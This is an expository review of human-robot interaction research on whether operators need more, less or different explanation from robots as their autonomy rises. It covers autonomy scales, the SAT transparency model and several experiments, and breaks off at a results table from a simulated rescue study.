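# How a robot's level of autonomy changes how much information its operator needs

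## Autonomy levels and two kinds of information

A robot's autonomy level is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task it does without its operator's input or consent. The operator is anyone who instructs the robot, supervises it or works beside it, whether or not they have professional training. A robot's transparency is how much it discloses about its state, actions, reasons and plans. A designer has to choose both, and researchers in human-robot interaction disagree about whether a change in autonomy level calls for a change in what the robot discloses.

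Olatunji, Markfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the interaction of Older Adults with Socially Assistive Robots*, programmed a robot arm to lay a table with a plate, a cup, a fork and a knife in two ways. In one mode, the arm asks on a screen which item to bring and waits for an answer before each move. In the other, it lays the whole table by itself, and the person has only a button to start and stop it. The arm does the lifting in both modes, but the second has the higher autonomy level because the person no longer chooses each item and its order, and only interrupts if something looks wrong.

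### How much of the task the robot does

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance and treated the operator's control as varying with the degree of automation. Their early scale gave later researchers terms for the levels between a machine that a person steers and one that runs alone. Ten-point scales are still in use. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, uses one that runs from level 1, where a person does everything, to level 10, where the robot decides and acts alone. At level 4, the robot proposes a decision and the person can choose another. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the robot's decision before the robot carries it out.

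Designers had traditionally given each job either to the person or to the machine, but an operator with no part in a job can be slow to notice when the machine gets it wrong. Endsley and Kaber therefore explored intermediate levels of automation, which keep the operator involved, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

A single number for autonomy does not specify which part of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, reduced these to sensing, planning and acting for robots. A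 remotely driven robot that swerves around obstacles has some autonomy in sensing and acting, while the person plans the route. A robot that receives a destination and finds its own way there has a good deal of autonomy in all three.

Beer and colleagues arranged the combinations in ten levels, from manual remote control to full autonomy. The table-laying arm that asks before each item resembles their "batch processing", in which the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. The arm that works alone resembles "supervisory control", in which the robot does everything while the person watches and can override it.

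A robot's autonomy level depends on its task and environment. Beer and colleagues give the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that navigates and cleans a flat floor by itself. If the task also includes picking objects up off the floor and emptying the dirt bin, the Roomba does only part of it, and it cannot clean stairs at all. One common measure of autonomy is the percentage of time a robot works without a person controlling it, with human intervention making up the rest. Beer and colleagues warn that this percentage also depends on the operator's trust, the usability of the controls and the robot's speed. For example, a nervous operator who keeps taking over would make the same robot look less autonomous. Counting the subtasks the robot completes partly avoids this problem.

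Scholars still dispute how useful the levels are. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, recount an exchange in which Kaber questioned the levels' value, Miller replied that they reduce a many-sided relationship to one dimension, and Endsley defended their benefits. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* makes the related criticism that researchers who define robot autonomy precisely have mostly reduced it to the amount of human involvement. If people hesitate to approach a robot, for example, a researcher who defines autonomy as the person having less control may attribute the hesitation to that loss of control, while one who defines it as a sophisticated mind may attribute it to the robot's apparent intelligence.

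Researchers who measure autonomy by human involvement can still grade the same robot differently. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, classifies a robot as fully autonomous if a person tells it to fetch food and it does the rest itself. Beer and colleagues would put it one step lower because the person supplied the goal. "High autonomy" may therefore describe quite different jobs for the operator in two experiments, and it is worth checking what the operator had to do in each before comparing the results.

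### What the robot is doing, and why

The autonomy level itself determines some of the communication between robot and user. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a robot that must get explicit agreement before each activity with one that announces what it is starting and continues unless the user objects. Asking for agreement keeps the user aware and in control but requires more back-and-forth. Continuing unless the user objects saves effort, though users may feel that the robot is taking over.

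Beyond these necessary exchanges, a designer can add two kinds of message. What-information reports the robot's state or action, such as "I am bringing the plate." Why-information gives the reason for that state or action, such as "because you asked me for it." In the table-laying study, a screen beside the user showed both kinds of message from the robot arm.

An operator can lack one kind of information without lacking the other. Beer and colleagues describe a field study in which scientists worked with a remote robot that searched a desert for signs of life. At medium autonomy the scientists had trouble understanding what the robot was doing, and at high autonomy they were confused about why it had made particular decisions.

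Researchers often sort such messages with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed for the US Army Research Laboratory. An "agent" here is a robot or a piece of software that acts with some independence. The model borrows from Endsley's account of situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. SAT turns these into three levels of information that an interface can offer:

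- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent took into account.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, the likelihood of success or failure, and how uncertain the projection is.

Chen and colleagues describe level 1 as "the what" and level 2 as "the why", so the two kinds of message fit the model well, except that level 1 also includes the agent's goals, which often answer a "why" question. For example, an arm might move a plate to set a place for a guest. Level 3 goes beyond both kinds of message. For the arm, it might be a notice that the table will be ready in two minutes.

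Operators also learn more from some why-information than from other why-information. A person who asked for the plate a moment ago learns nothing from "because you asked me for it". Chen and colleagues discuss a map for commanding several unmanned vehicles, on which an icon's size shows how soon a vehicle can reach the target and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. The operator can see from the map that the agent passed over the closest vehicle because it lacked the right equipment, which the operator could not easily have worked out otherwise.

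The SAT levels do not have to be presented together. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. Experiments nonetheless tend to add each level to the ones before it. A later review by Chen and colleagues, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes a test with a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants used four displays: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three with added information about uncertainty. The fuller message in the table-laying study also combined levels, giving the action together with the reason.

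In most of this research, "why" messages also include the "what", which makes sense because a reason is hard to interpret without the action it explains. Compared with "what" messages alone, they therefore give the operator a new kind of information and more to read. If people do worse with them, the reasons may have been unhelpful or the display may have become too long. An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing messages of equal length, one with a reason and one with further detail about the action.

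### How researchers measure the effects

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. To measure it, researchers commonly pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask the operator what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. This is a stronger test than asking people how well they understood, because the answers are right or wrong.

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, time pressure and effort. Extra messages should raise workload because the operator has more to process. Chen and colleagues note that some information can offset part of this increase. If the robot displays its own projection of success, the operator doesn't have to work one out.

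Cameras or observers can record gaze, the time a person spends looking at the robot or the screen. Olatunji, Markfeld and colleagues treated gaze on the robot and the time the person was active as signs of engagement. They treated the robot's idle time and the total task time as signs of how smoothly the person and robot worked together. These measures are objective but ambiguous. A person may look at a screen for a long time because they are interested, because they are confused or because the message is long. Idle time also depends on autonomy, because a robot that must wait for consent stands still for longer, however good its messages are.

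Trust is harder to measure, because the trust people report can differ from how they behave. Questionnaires record reported trust, while reliance is what the operator actually leaves to the robot. Chen and colleagues define reliance more narrowly, as how far an operator consults only the agent when making a decision, and they use "compliance" for whether the operator follows the agent's suggestion. Under these definitions, an operator may consult only the robot and still reject most of its plans.

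Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a robot and how reliable the robot is. Researchers can look for it in the operator's decisions. An operator uses the robot properly by accepting a correct suggestion or by overriding a wrong one and fixing it. Accepting a wrong suggestion is misuse, which suggests too much trust, while overriding a correct one is disuse, which suggests too little. Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. A clear view of an unreliable robot should lower trust. Higher trust ratings after an explanation therefore don't show, on their own, whether the explanation helped.

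### How a two-by-two experiment works

To find out whether the best kind of message depends on autonomy level, an experimenter has to vary both. The simplest design has two autonomy levels and two kinds of message, which makes four conditions. The invented ratings below show how satisfied people might be with a robot in each condition, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | "What" | "What plus why" | Effect of adding the reason |
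|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| High autonomy | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Adding a reason lowers the score by one point at low autonomy and raises it by one point at high autonomy. The difference between these two effects is 1 − (−1) = 2. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Each kind of message averages 3.5 across the two autonomy levels, so an experimenter who looked only at the averages would conclude that explanations make no difference. If the reason had added one point at both levels, the difference between the effects would be zero, and explanations would be worth having at either level.

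An interaction effect can be statistically sound without meaning that people prefer different messages at different levels of autonomy. If including a reason raised a message's rating by half a point at low autonomy and two points at high autonomy, the interaction would be 1.5 points, but people would prefer the fuller message at both levels. Similarly, an interaction in how long people look at the robot shows that their attention shifted, but it does not show which message they wanted or which one helped them.

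Interactions also take many participants to detect. Suppose that *n* different people rate each of the four conditions, and that ratings within a condition have a standard deviation of *s*. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is *s*/√*n* for the average effect of adding a reason. It is twice as large, 2*s*/√*n*, for the difference of differences, and halving it would take four times as many people. With ten people per condition and a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference of differences is about 0.63 points. An interaction of 2 points would stand out clearly, but an interaction of 1 point could easily be chance. Having each person try several conditions helps, because their habit of rating high or low then cancels out. In the table-laying study, each person tried both kinds of message but only one autonomy level.

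A robot's autonomy level may affect whether its operator should be told only what it is doing or also why. Operators may need more explanation as autonomy rises, because they see less of how each decision was made. Or they may need less information, because they have less to do. A third possibility is that the need depends on the task, regardless of the autonomy level.

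## More explanation or less as the robot does more alone

A person who picks each item for the table-laying arm knows why it is fetching a fork. If they only press start and let the arm lay the whole table, they may not know why the fork came before the plate, and may not care. Some researchers favour more explanation at high autonomy because they are concerned about this gap in the person's knowledge. Others favour less information, arguing that the person handed over the job to avoid thinking about such details.

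### The case for more explanation

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to assign work to a robot, from narrow to broad: ordering single actions, such as "go right"; calling up a set procedure, such as a standard search of an area; and setting a goal and letting the robot choose the method. A more autonomous robot can accept broader assignments. An operator who sets only the goal has not compared the possible methods or seen which ones the robot rejected, and so cannot reconstruct the choice from memory. Alonso and de la Puente likewise expect a robot's behaviour to be harder to observe and predict at high autonomy, whereas people who do nearly everything themselves know how the work is going.

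Training can fill part of this gap. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, recommends teaching operators what a robot is for and how it reaches decisions. For example, operators might know that a rescue robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. If they learned that the sensors were no longer trustworthy, they could steer the robot themselves without waiting for it to explain its choices. Training goes out of date, however, if the robot keeps learning. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on how people work with AI systems, largely in military settings, says such systems will need more transparency and explanation because operators' understanding will lag behind the changes. This reason for explaining more applies to learning systems at any level of autonomy, but not to a robot that works entirely alone and never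 changes how it makes decisions.

A more autonomous robot can also surprise its operator in more ways. Kox and colleagues give the example of a drone that correctly changes course to avoid a collision. An operator who doesn't know about the obstacle may think the drone is malfunctioning and take manual control unnecessarily.

Kox and colleagues tested a surprise of this kind with 82 people on a simulated military mission. Participants followed a four-legged robot to a supply drop site while counting barrels that stood for possible bombs. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, but in the main mission it left the agreed route because the riverbed had dried up, which participants could not yet see. Half of them heard regular updates from the robot, including the reason for the detour, and half heard nothing. Just after the turn, those who had heard the reason rated the robot's trustworthiness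 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gap was still 0.8 points after participants learned how the mission had ended.

This result supports explaining a surprise, but it can't show that explanations matter more as autonomy rises, because the robot's autonomy level was the same for everyone. The silent robot also didn't say what it was doing, so the reason itself may not have made the difference. Participants couldn't use the explanation to make any decision, since they had to stay close to the robot wherever it went. For about half of them, the riverbed turned out to be impassable and the mission failed, but the researchers found no sign that the explanation improved the robot's ratings less in that group.

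Operators may also have to take the job back. Someone who has been watching a robot instead of doing the work can lose track of the situation, notice a failure late and struggle to resume control. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Complacency makes it worse, because an operator who trusts the robot too much checks it less. Alonso and de la Puente therefore consider information about a robot's intent and reasoning especially necessary at high autonomy. The National Academies committee cites Wickens and colleagues' review of 15 studies, which found significant support for transparency as a remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem.

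The committee presents that review as evidence for "display transparency", a real-time view of what a system is doing, and treats explanations of past actions separately. An operator who suddenly has to take over steering a moving robot needs to know where it is, what it is doing and what is about to happen. A reason helps if it identifies the fault, such as a dead camera, but the operator doesn't immediately need the reasons for the robot's last ten turns. The out-of-the-loop problem is therefore a better argument for showing what is happening and what is likely to happen next than for explaining the robot's behavior.

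Operators may have to answer for the result as well. *Hazardous machinery* reports three experiments on how people assign blame when machines cause harm. Participants blamed a machine more when it was described as an autonomous robot, but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about as much either way. Operators therefore can't count on the robot's autonomy as an excuse, and have good reason to want to know why it acted. They can learn this afterwards if they only have to account for an accident, and need to know earlier only if they could still stop the robot.

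### Whether blame shows a need for explanation

Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, ran a two-by-two experiment that varied a robot's autonomy and whether it explained its behaviour. They drew on observations of a hospital delivery robot and asked who gets the credit and blame when people share a job with a robot. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, describe the experiment's task as cooperative manufacturing. According to Lyons, the robot's explanations concerned behaviour that people had not expected.

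Participants gave the more autonomous robot more credit and blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained itself, participants blamed each other less, but they did not blame the robot less. Explanation reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous, as supporters of more explanation would expect.

Lyons, who worked at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, inferred that transparency will become more important as robots gain autonomy. According to Lyons, Kim and Hinds found that explanations led people to blame the robot more and others less, but in their abstract they report only that explanations did not reduce blame of the robot.

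Whichever version is right, blame is a poor measure of how much information people need. Reducing blame is an improvement only if the blame was undeserved. If a coworker had handed the robot the wrong part, an explanation that led people to blame the coworker less would have misled them. An explanation can also be useful without changing blame. For example, someone who learns that an arm has stopped because its gripper jammed knows what to fix.

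A robot's autonomy also affects who gets blamed when no explanation is given. North Carolina State University reported that participants in an experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan usually blamed the robot if they had heard that it was autonomous and a human was only monitoring it. *Who is responsible?* (2025) gives a milder account of the same experiment, in which an autonomous robot received almost as much blame as the human, and a non-autonomous robot received about as much as environmental factors. It also cites a study with the opposite pattern, in which people held partners with less apparent agency more responsible.

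*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports a negative result from an attempt to change how autonomous an AI system seemed, but cautions that autonomy may still affect blame. Participants blamed a system more if its decision led to a patient's death. This is another reason not to use blame as a measure of how much information an operator needs, since a death can't change what the operator needed to know beforehand.

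Kim and Hinds's result suggests that explanations can change people's judgements of each other more when a robot is more autonomous. To show that people also need explanations more, an experimenter would have to measure whether explanations helped them find a fault, predict the robot's next move or decide when to step in.

### The case for less information

Operators use information to make decisions, and an autonomous robot leaves them fewer to make. An operator who chooses every item for the table has to keep track of what the arm has already brought, while one who has only a start and stop button mainly has to know whether to press stop.

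People also delegate so that they can attend to something else. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation usually cannot save people mental effort if they have to be aware of everything it is doing and why. Kox and colleagues' participants, for example, had to count barrels, and they would have had less attention for counting if the robot had justified every step.

A robot that asks for consent needs to give its operator a reason for each request. At level 4 of the ten-point scale for farm robots, for example, the operator can hardly judge the robot's proposal without knowing the reasons for it. A level 10 robot makes no proposals, so it doesn't need to give reasons for them.

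By this argument, though, the need for reasons would first rise with autonomy, because at level 1 the person does everything and needs no reasons from the robot. The need would fall only after the levels at which the robot makes proposals. An experiment that compares only two levels could therefore find a rise or a fall, depending on which two the researchers chose.

Long messages can also overload people. The National Academies committee warns that operators generally can't absorb extensive explanations at busy moments. But a reason can be as short as "The river is dry", while a detailed status report can fill a screen. The risk of overload is therefore a reason to keep both explanations and status reports short and well timed. It doesn't clearly favour telling operators less at high autonomy. Alonso and de la Puente associate low autonomy with a high workload, because the operator has to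 process everything. An operator who is steering a robot by hand may have less attention to spare for messages than one who is supervising it, unless the supervisor has taken on other work.

The case for less information also depends on each remaining decision needing no more support than before. Suppose a robot asks about everything, and its operator makes 12 decisions during a job with one piece of information for each, or 12 pieces in total. If the robot works alone, the operator might make only two decisions but need five pieces for each, or 10 in total. An autonomous robot could therefore send fewer messages and still have to explain more in each one.

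Lyons gives an example of a decision that needs a lot of support. A rescue robot is about to search a mountainous area, where its sensors are worse at detecting signs of life. The operator can let it continue, use a different robot or send a human search party. This may be the operator's only decision in the mission, but the choice depends on the terrain, the sensors and how far their performance will drop.

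Operators supervising a robot must also keep deciding whether to step in. They can safely ignore that decision only if the robot alerts them whenever it needs help. The National Academies committee points out that some systems can't detect when they are near their limits, so a robot may need help even when it hasn't raised an alarm.

Miller still thinks automation should communicate, but that what it communicates should depend on how a person delegates the task. For example, if an operator tells a robot to cross a river by the bridge, the robot should report if it goes another way. If the operator asks only that it arrive by noon, the robot can choose the crossing without comment but should report a delay.

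### Where the two views conflict

The table below sets out what each view would recommend for a highly autonomous robot in four situations.

| Situation | More explanation as autonomy rises | Less information as autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | The robot gives reasons as it works | The robot works quietly, with at most a brief status display |
| Unexpected action | The robot explains every departure from what the operator expected | The robot reports departures that break the operator's instructions or call for a decision |
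| Takeover | The robot has kept the operator informed all along | The robot gives a short summary when it hands over |
| Later review | The robot provides its full reasons | The robot provides the reasons the reviewer asks for |

The conflict is clearest in routine work. A robot that explains every plate it puts down takes up the attention that delegating the work had freed, and its explanations soon become repetitive. The best argument for explaining routine work is that it teaches the operator how the robot makes decisions, which could help when something goes wrong. The National Academies committee expects explanations in fast-moving work to help mainly by improving people's understanding for future occasions. Operators most need to learn this while the robot is new to them, and they can learn much of it in training. For experienced operators, a robot that doesn't explain its routine work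 seems the better default.

The two views often agree after an unexpected action. Kox and colleagues had told participants to follow the planned route strictly, because the helicopter pilot was relying on it. The robot's detour broke those instructions, so even Miller's account of delegation supports reporting it. The views still differ over small surprises. If the table-laying arm brings the cup before the plate, a supporter of more explanation would want to know why, while a supporter of less information would see no need for an explanation because the person has nothing to decide.

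When a robot surprises its operator, a report of its current step can be enough, without why-information. Lyons describes a rescue robot that hovers for a long time. Operators who believe it is returning to base will suspect a problem, but those who know it is checking a victim for signs of life will understand the delay.

Deciding how much to tell the operator is harder when they may have to take over, because they have to prepare for that during routine work. If the robot can give a minute's warning, a short summary may be enough. If it can fail without warning, the operator must already be following the situation, which takes attention even on days when nothing goes wrong. The right amount of information therefore depends on how much notice the robot can give and how much harm a slow response could do, and two robots with the same autonomy level can differ in both. *From testbeds to high-stakes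 work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI systems, similarly concludes that more autonomy is neither always helpful nor always harmful. The outcome depends partly on how smoothly responsibility shifts and whether the person can stay aware of the situation.

The National Academies committee describes a related dispute about when to inform operators. Some researchers expect real-time displays to become more important as AI systems learn, because the systems will become harder for operators to predict. Others believe that people in demanding military work will be too busy to evaluate a system while it runs, and would inform them beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee leaves the question open and recommends studying it separately for different kinds of operation. Both groups want operators to understand the system, so they don't disagree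 about how much operators should eventually know.

The reasons to limit a robot's explanations mostly stop applying when someone reviews its actions later. The reviewer has time to read, is not supervising the robot at the same time, and may have to explain an accident to someone else. Some people ask for auditable records for this purpose. A robot can keep such records without interrupting anyone, but it has to store the reasons for its actions as it works, including those it never shows the operator.

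## The view that the task sets the need for information

Some researchers suspect that the need for information depends on the task rather than the autonomy level. If the table-laying arm works alone and its user has only a start and stop button, the user hardly needs reasons for what it does while it puts out forks and plates. If the same arm carries a pan of hot soup past a child, the user will want to know which way it is going and why it chose that route. The arm is equally autonomous in both tasks, but the user needs more information about the second because the soup could burn someone.

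On this view, the need for information depends on the task and the person's part in it. The relevant factors are risk (how much harm a wrong action could do), complexity (how much goes into a decision), familiarity (how well the person already knows the task), and interdependence (how far the person and the robot need each other's actions to finish it).

On this view, a change in autonomy level matters only if it changes one of these factors, and it can change them in opposite directions. A robot arm that no longer asks for consent can get further with a mistake before anyone notices, which raises the risk. It also no longer waits for its user, which lowers interdependence. The need for information could therefore rise, fall or stay the same as autonomy increases.

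### Why autonomy can seem to matter when only the task does

People give machines more autonomy for some tasks than for others. For *Adapt and Overcome* (2022), Hauptman and colleagues surveyed 103 people about an AI teammate that helps a team respond to computer incidents, and interviewed 22 of them. They concluded that a team could set the AI's autonomy level at each stage according to how formal and predictable the work was. Formal, predictable work probably also needs little explanation, so high autonomy and short explanations could go together without either causing the other.

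In an invented example, the operators of a warehouse robot want a reason for 10% of its trips with boxes and 60% of its trips with chemical drums, whether or not the robot has to ask permission first. The warehouse lets the robot work alone mainly with boxes, so of every 100 trips it makes without asking, 90 are with boxes and 10 are with drums. Operators want a reason for 9 + 6 = 15 of them. Of every 100 trips that need permission, 10 are with boxes and 90 are with drums, and operators want a reason for 1 + 54 = 55. Comparing only the totals would make it look as if autonomy greatly reduces the need for explanation, although it makes no difference for boxes or for drums.

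An experimenter can avoid this mistake by changing the autonomy level but keeping the task the same. If only the task matters, adding a reason should have the same effect at both levels. The effect should change if the experimenter instead changes the task but not how the robot decides.

### An experiment on asking permission and giving reasons

Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, kept the task nearly the same. They asked 44 people to set up small computer networks in a training simulator, each with an AI teammate that communicated by text chat. The participant powered the devices and dragged cables between them, while the teammate configured the software. Before the teammate could work on a device, the participant had to connect a console cable to it. Participants learned only afterwards that the "AI" was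 a researcher following a script.

In the low-autonomy group, the teammate asked permission for every action and could not continue without it. In the high-autonomy group, it announced each action and went ahead. Everyone did two exercises, one with low explanation and one with high, and the researchers varied which came first. With low explanation, the teammate reported only when it started and finished a task. With high explanation, it also opened a console window that showed its commands and explained why it had used them.

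After each exercise, participants rated the teammate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Average trust was 1.77 with high explanation and 1.96 with low. Competence ratings were also lower with high explanation, averaging 1.67 compared with 1.84. The table gives the p-value for each effect, which is the chance of a result at least this large if the effect did not exist. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

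| Rating | Effect of explanation | Effect of autonomy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Competence | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Awareness of the teammate's actions | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Understanding of why it acted | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The results appear to show that people thought less of the teammate when it explained more, whether or not it asked permission. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that the messages interrupted people's work and made the teammate seem less independent. They also point out that the task was simple and suitable for beginners. Of the 44 participants, 37 had some experience with information technology or networking. Only 14% asked the teammate for further explanation, and the reasons it gave did not significantly improve how well people felt they understood its actions.

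None of the four ratings showed an interaction effect, as supporters of the task view would expect when the task stays the same. But the sample was too small to rule one out. The published statistics imply that the effect of explanation on trust, 0.19 points, has a standard error of about 0.09 points. If the two autonomy groups were the same size, the difference between their effects has a standard error twice as large, about 0.18 points. The estimated difference is about 0.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.50. Explanation could therefore have lowered trust by more than 0.4 points in one group and made almost no difference in the other.

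The difference in autonomy was also small. In both groups, the participant moved the cables and the teammate configured the devices, which it could not reach until the participant had connected them. Participants in the low-autonomy group had to approve each action, but the task was a beginner's exercise in a simulator, so a wrong approval would have done no harm. A real operator who approves changes to a hospital's network would have more use for the reasons for them.

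### Problems with the trust result

Besides differing in the reasons given, the high-explanation condition had more messages and a console display, which the researchers added after pilot participants indicated that they needed more information to notice the difference between conditions. Participants may have disliked the interruptions or the extra window rather than the reasons themselves.

The ratings are also surprisingly low. On the stated scale, an average below 2 means that people generally disagreed that the teammate was trustworthy, could be trusted to complete its tasks and did not need monitoring. This is hard to explain, because the researchers had rehearsed the script in pilot sessions and planned no failures for the teammate. Hauptman and colleagues do not comment on the low averages.

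One possible explanation is that "strongly agree" was recorded as 1 and "strongly disagree" as 5. On the stated scale, the trust ratings would then be 4.23 with high explanation and 4.04 with low explanation, so people would have trusted the teammate more when it explained more. Nothing in the paper confirms this, but the direction of the main result depends on it, so the experiment is weak evidence that explanations reduce trust. Reversed coding would not explain the missing interaction, because reversing a scale changes an interaction's sign but not its size.

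The text also describes the high-autonomy teammate as "significantly more competent" than the low-autonomy one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.23), as the same passage correctly reports a few sentences earlier.

### What participants wanted from an AI teammate

Hauptman and colleagues then held two online design sessions with 12 of the participants. They asked the participants to imagine working on a university's IT help team with an AI that changes the settings of devices on the campus network. The AI would first respond to an incident with nearly full autonomy, then drop to partial autonomy once the team started to contain the problem. Participants wrote down what they would want the AI to explain, how and when, and then discussed their answers.

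Almost all participants rejected a linear link between the AI's autonomy level and how much it should explain. They wanted explanations to depend on what each person needed to know at a given moment. The researchers drew four factors from the discussions that determine this "need to know".

The first factor is the AI's confidence in its decision. Participants wanted an indicator of this confidence, and one suggested that the AI could just act and report the outcome when its confidence was above a set level. If its confidence fell in an unfamiliar situation, the team would see this on the indicator and know to look more closely and perhaps reduce the AI's autonomy.

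A task's complexity also affects how much information people need, and how complex it is depends partly on the person. A computer scientist does not need "NLP" spelled out, but a new colleague from another field might. Participants also wanted the AI to remember what it had already explained, and one said that being asked the same question a third time would make him angry.

Participants linked the need for information most clearly to risk. A network engineer in one session said that "explainability increases as both risk and complexity of the action increases". Participants compared the AI with a human colleague, who would be expected to pause before a dangerous step and tell the team what they intended to do and why.

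The last factor is whether people can check the AI's explanations later. Participants expected a human team leader to be accountable for the AI's mistakes, so they wanted the AI's reasons in the ticketing system where the team already recorded its work.

Some of these factors do not describe the task. Confidence is a property of the AI's decision, and the ability to check explanations depends on how the team keeps records. Interdependence is not on the list, although the participants' concern about actions that affect the rest of the team is similar. The sessions therefore support the claim that people's need for information depends on the particular decision and on who has to deal with its results, which is broader than the name "task view" suggests.

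The same participants also wanted the AI to provide more written explanation as its autonomy increased. Their rejection of a linear link concerned explanations during work, which people want only when something is risky, new or uncertain. Written explanations are for afterwards, when people may have to reconstruct a decision in which no human took part, and there are more such decisions when the AI does more alone.

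Hauptman and colleagues suggest that an AI could work at a higher autonomy level if it can file its explanations in a lasting record, because its teammates can consult the record at any time. An AI that runs on a disconnected computer and can communicate only through a chat that may disappear should have less autonomy. They therefore treat the need for records as a limit on autonomy, whereas supporters of more explanation usually take the autonomy level as given and ask how much the robot should explain.

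The wish for records is still hard to explain if autonomy matters only through the task. An experienced network engineer can know a task perfectly and not know why the AI changed a particular setting overnight, because the AI made the decision alone. This would be true even if the task were simple and familiar. The AI's autonomy creates this gap in the engineer's knowledge, and risk affects how much the gap matters. The view that the task sets the need for information is more convincing for messages during the work than for records of it.

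These were the opinions of 12 volunteers who had just finished a low-risk exercise, so they show what people expect to want. The imagined AI also lost autonomy as the incident progressed, so it is hard to tell whether participants were responding to its autonomy level or to the stage of the incident. The researchers recommend that an AI score each task by its complexity and risk and adjust its explanations to match, but they did not build or test such a system.

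### Evidence on familiarity and risk

Hauptman and colleagues cite a study by Paleja and colleagues that gives some support to the factors the participants named. In the study, people worked with an AI teammate in the video game Minecraft. Explanations improved novices' performance but did not clearly help experienced players. An explanation in the form of a full decision tree overloaded the novices. People who know little about a task may therefore need more explanation but be able to absorb less of it at once.

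Risk is harder to study because people in a simulator are never in danger. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) reports an experiment that varied something close to risk. In it, 72 people were in charge of a simulated firefighting robot that faced choices such as whether to put out a fire or first evacuate an injured person. The robot judged how morally sensitive each decision was, made the less sensitive ones itself, and passed the others to the operator, who could always take a decision back.

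Each participant worked with two versions of the robot, a more autonomous one that kept most decisions and a less autonomous one. A third of the participants received no additional information, a third saw which features of the situation had most influenced the robot's choice of who should decide, and a third saw the likely consequences of each option. People took back more decisions when the robot explained consequences, especially if the decisions were morally sensitive.

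People also intervened more when they saw likely consequences than when they saw the features that influenced the robot. Those features are why-information, while likely consequences belong to level 3 of the SAT model, which covers projected outcomes. In a dangerous situation, a forecast may be more useful to an operator than a longer justification.

Taking a decision back from the robot does not prove that someone needed the explanation or then decided better. Verhagen also found that participants agreed more with the less autonomous robot and trusted it more on moral matters, so people had views about its autonomy level as well as about the stakes. Still, designers who want people to take responsibility for sensitive decisions have some reason to show the consequences of those decisions, even if the robot reports nothing about routine ones.

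### How interdependence changes what people know

The most detailed evidence on interdependence comes from *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022). In this study, 72 people searched a simulated disaster area with a virtual robot called RescueBot. Each person and robot had ten minutes to find eight injured victims among 28 people and animals and deliver them in a set order. Every participant did the task once with low interdependence and once with high.

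With low interdependence, the participant and the robot each had four victims to rescue and a separate drop-off point. With high interdependence, they shared all eight victims and one drop-off point, so either could hold up the other. In this condition, the robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, and it asked the participant for help with both.

The researchers assigned 18 people to each of four versions of the robot:

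- The silent robot sent messages only when it needed help.
- The reporting robot gave what-information, such as which area it was moving to. The researchers call this version "transparent", a narrower use of the word than the usual one.
- The explaining robot added why-information to each message, such as which victim it was going to pick up there.
- The adaptive robot gave most explanations only once and then went back to plain reports. When less than five minutes remained, it also stopped sending two kinds of routine message.

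All four versions moved and searched the same way. The researchers measured situation awareness by pausing each task twice and asking eight questions about the robot, such as where it was, which victims it had found and what it would do next. Workload scores could range from 0 to 100. Reliance was the share of victims that the participant found first but left for the robot to rescue.

The table lists the result for low interdependence first, then high. For trust and reliance, the researchers ranked all 144 scores from lowest to highest, so the average rank is 72.5.

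| Robot | Situation awareness (% correct) | Workload | Trust (mean rank) | Reliance (mean rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18 / 56 | 39 / 45 | 34 / 33 | 80 / 33 |
| Reporting | 42 / 59 | 35 / 39 | 97 / 73 | 97 / 42 |
| Explaining | 47 / 71 | 30 / 37 | 96 / 71 | 96 / 60 |
| Adaptive | 44 / 69 | 34 / 37 | 96 / 80 | 110 / 62 |

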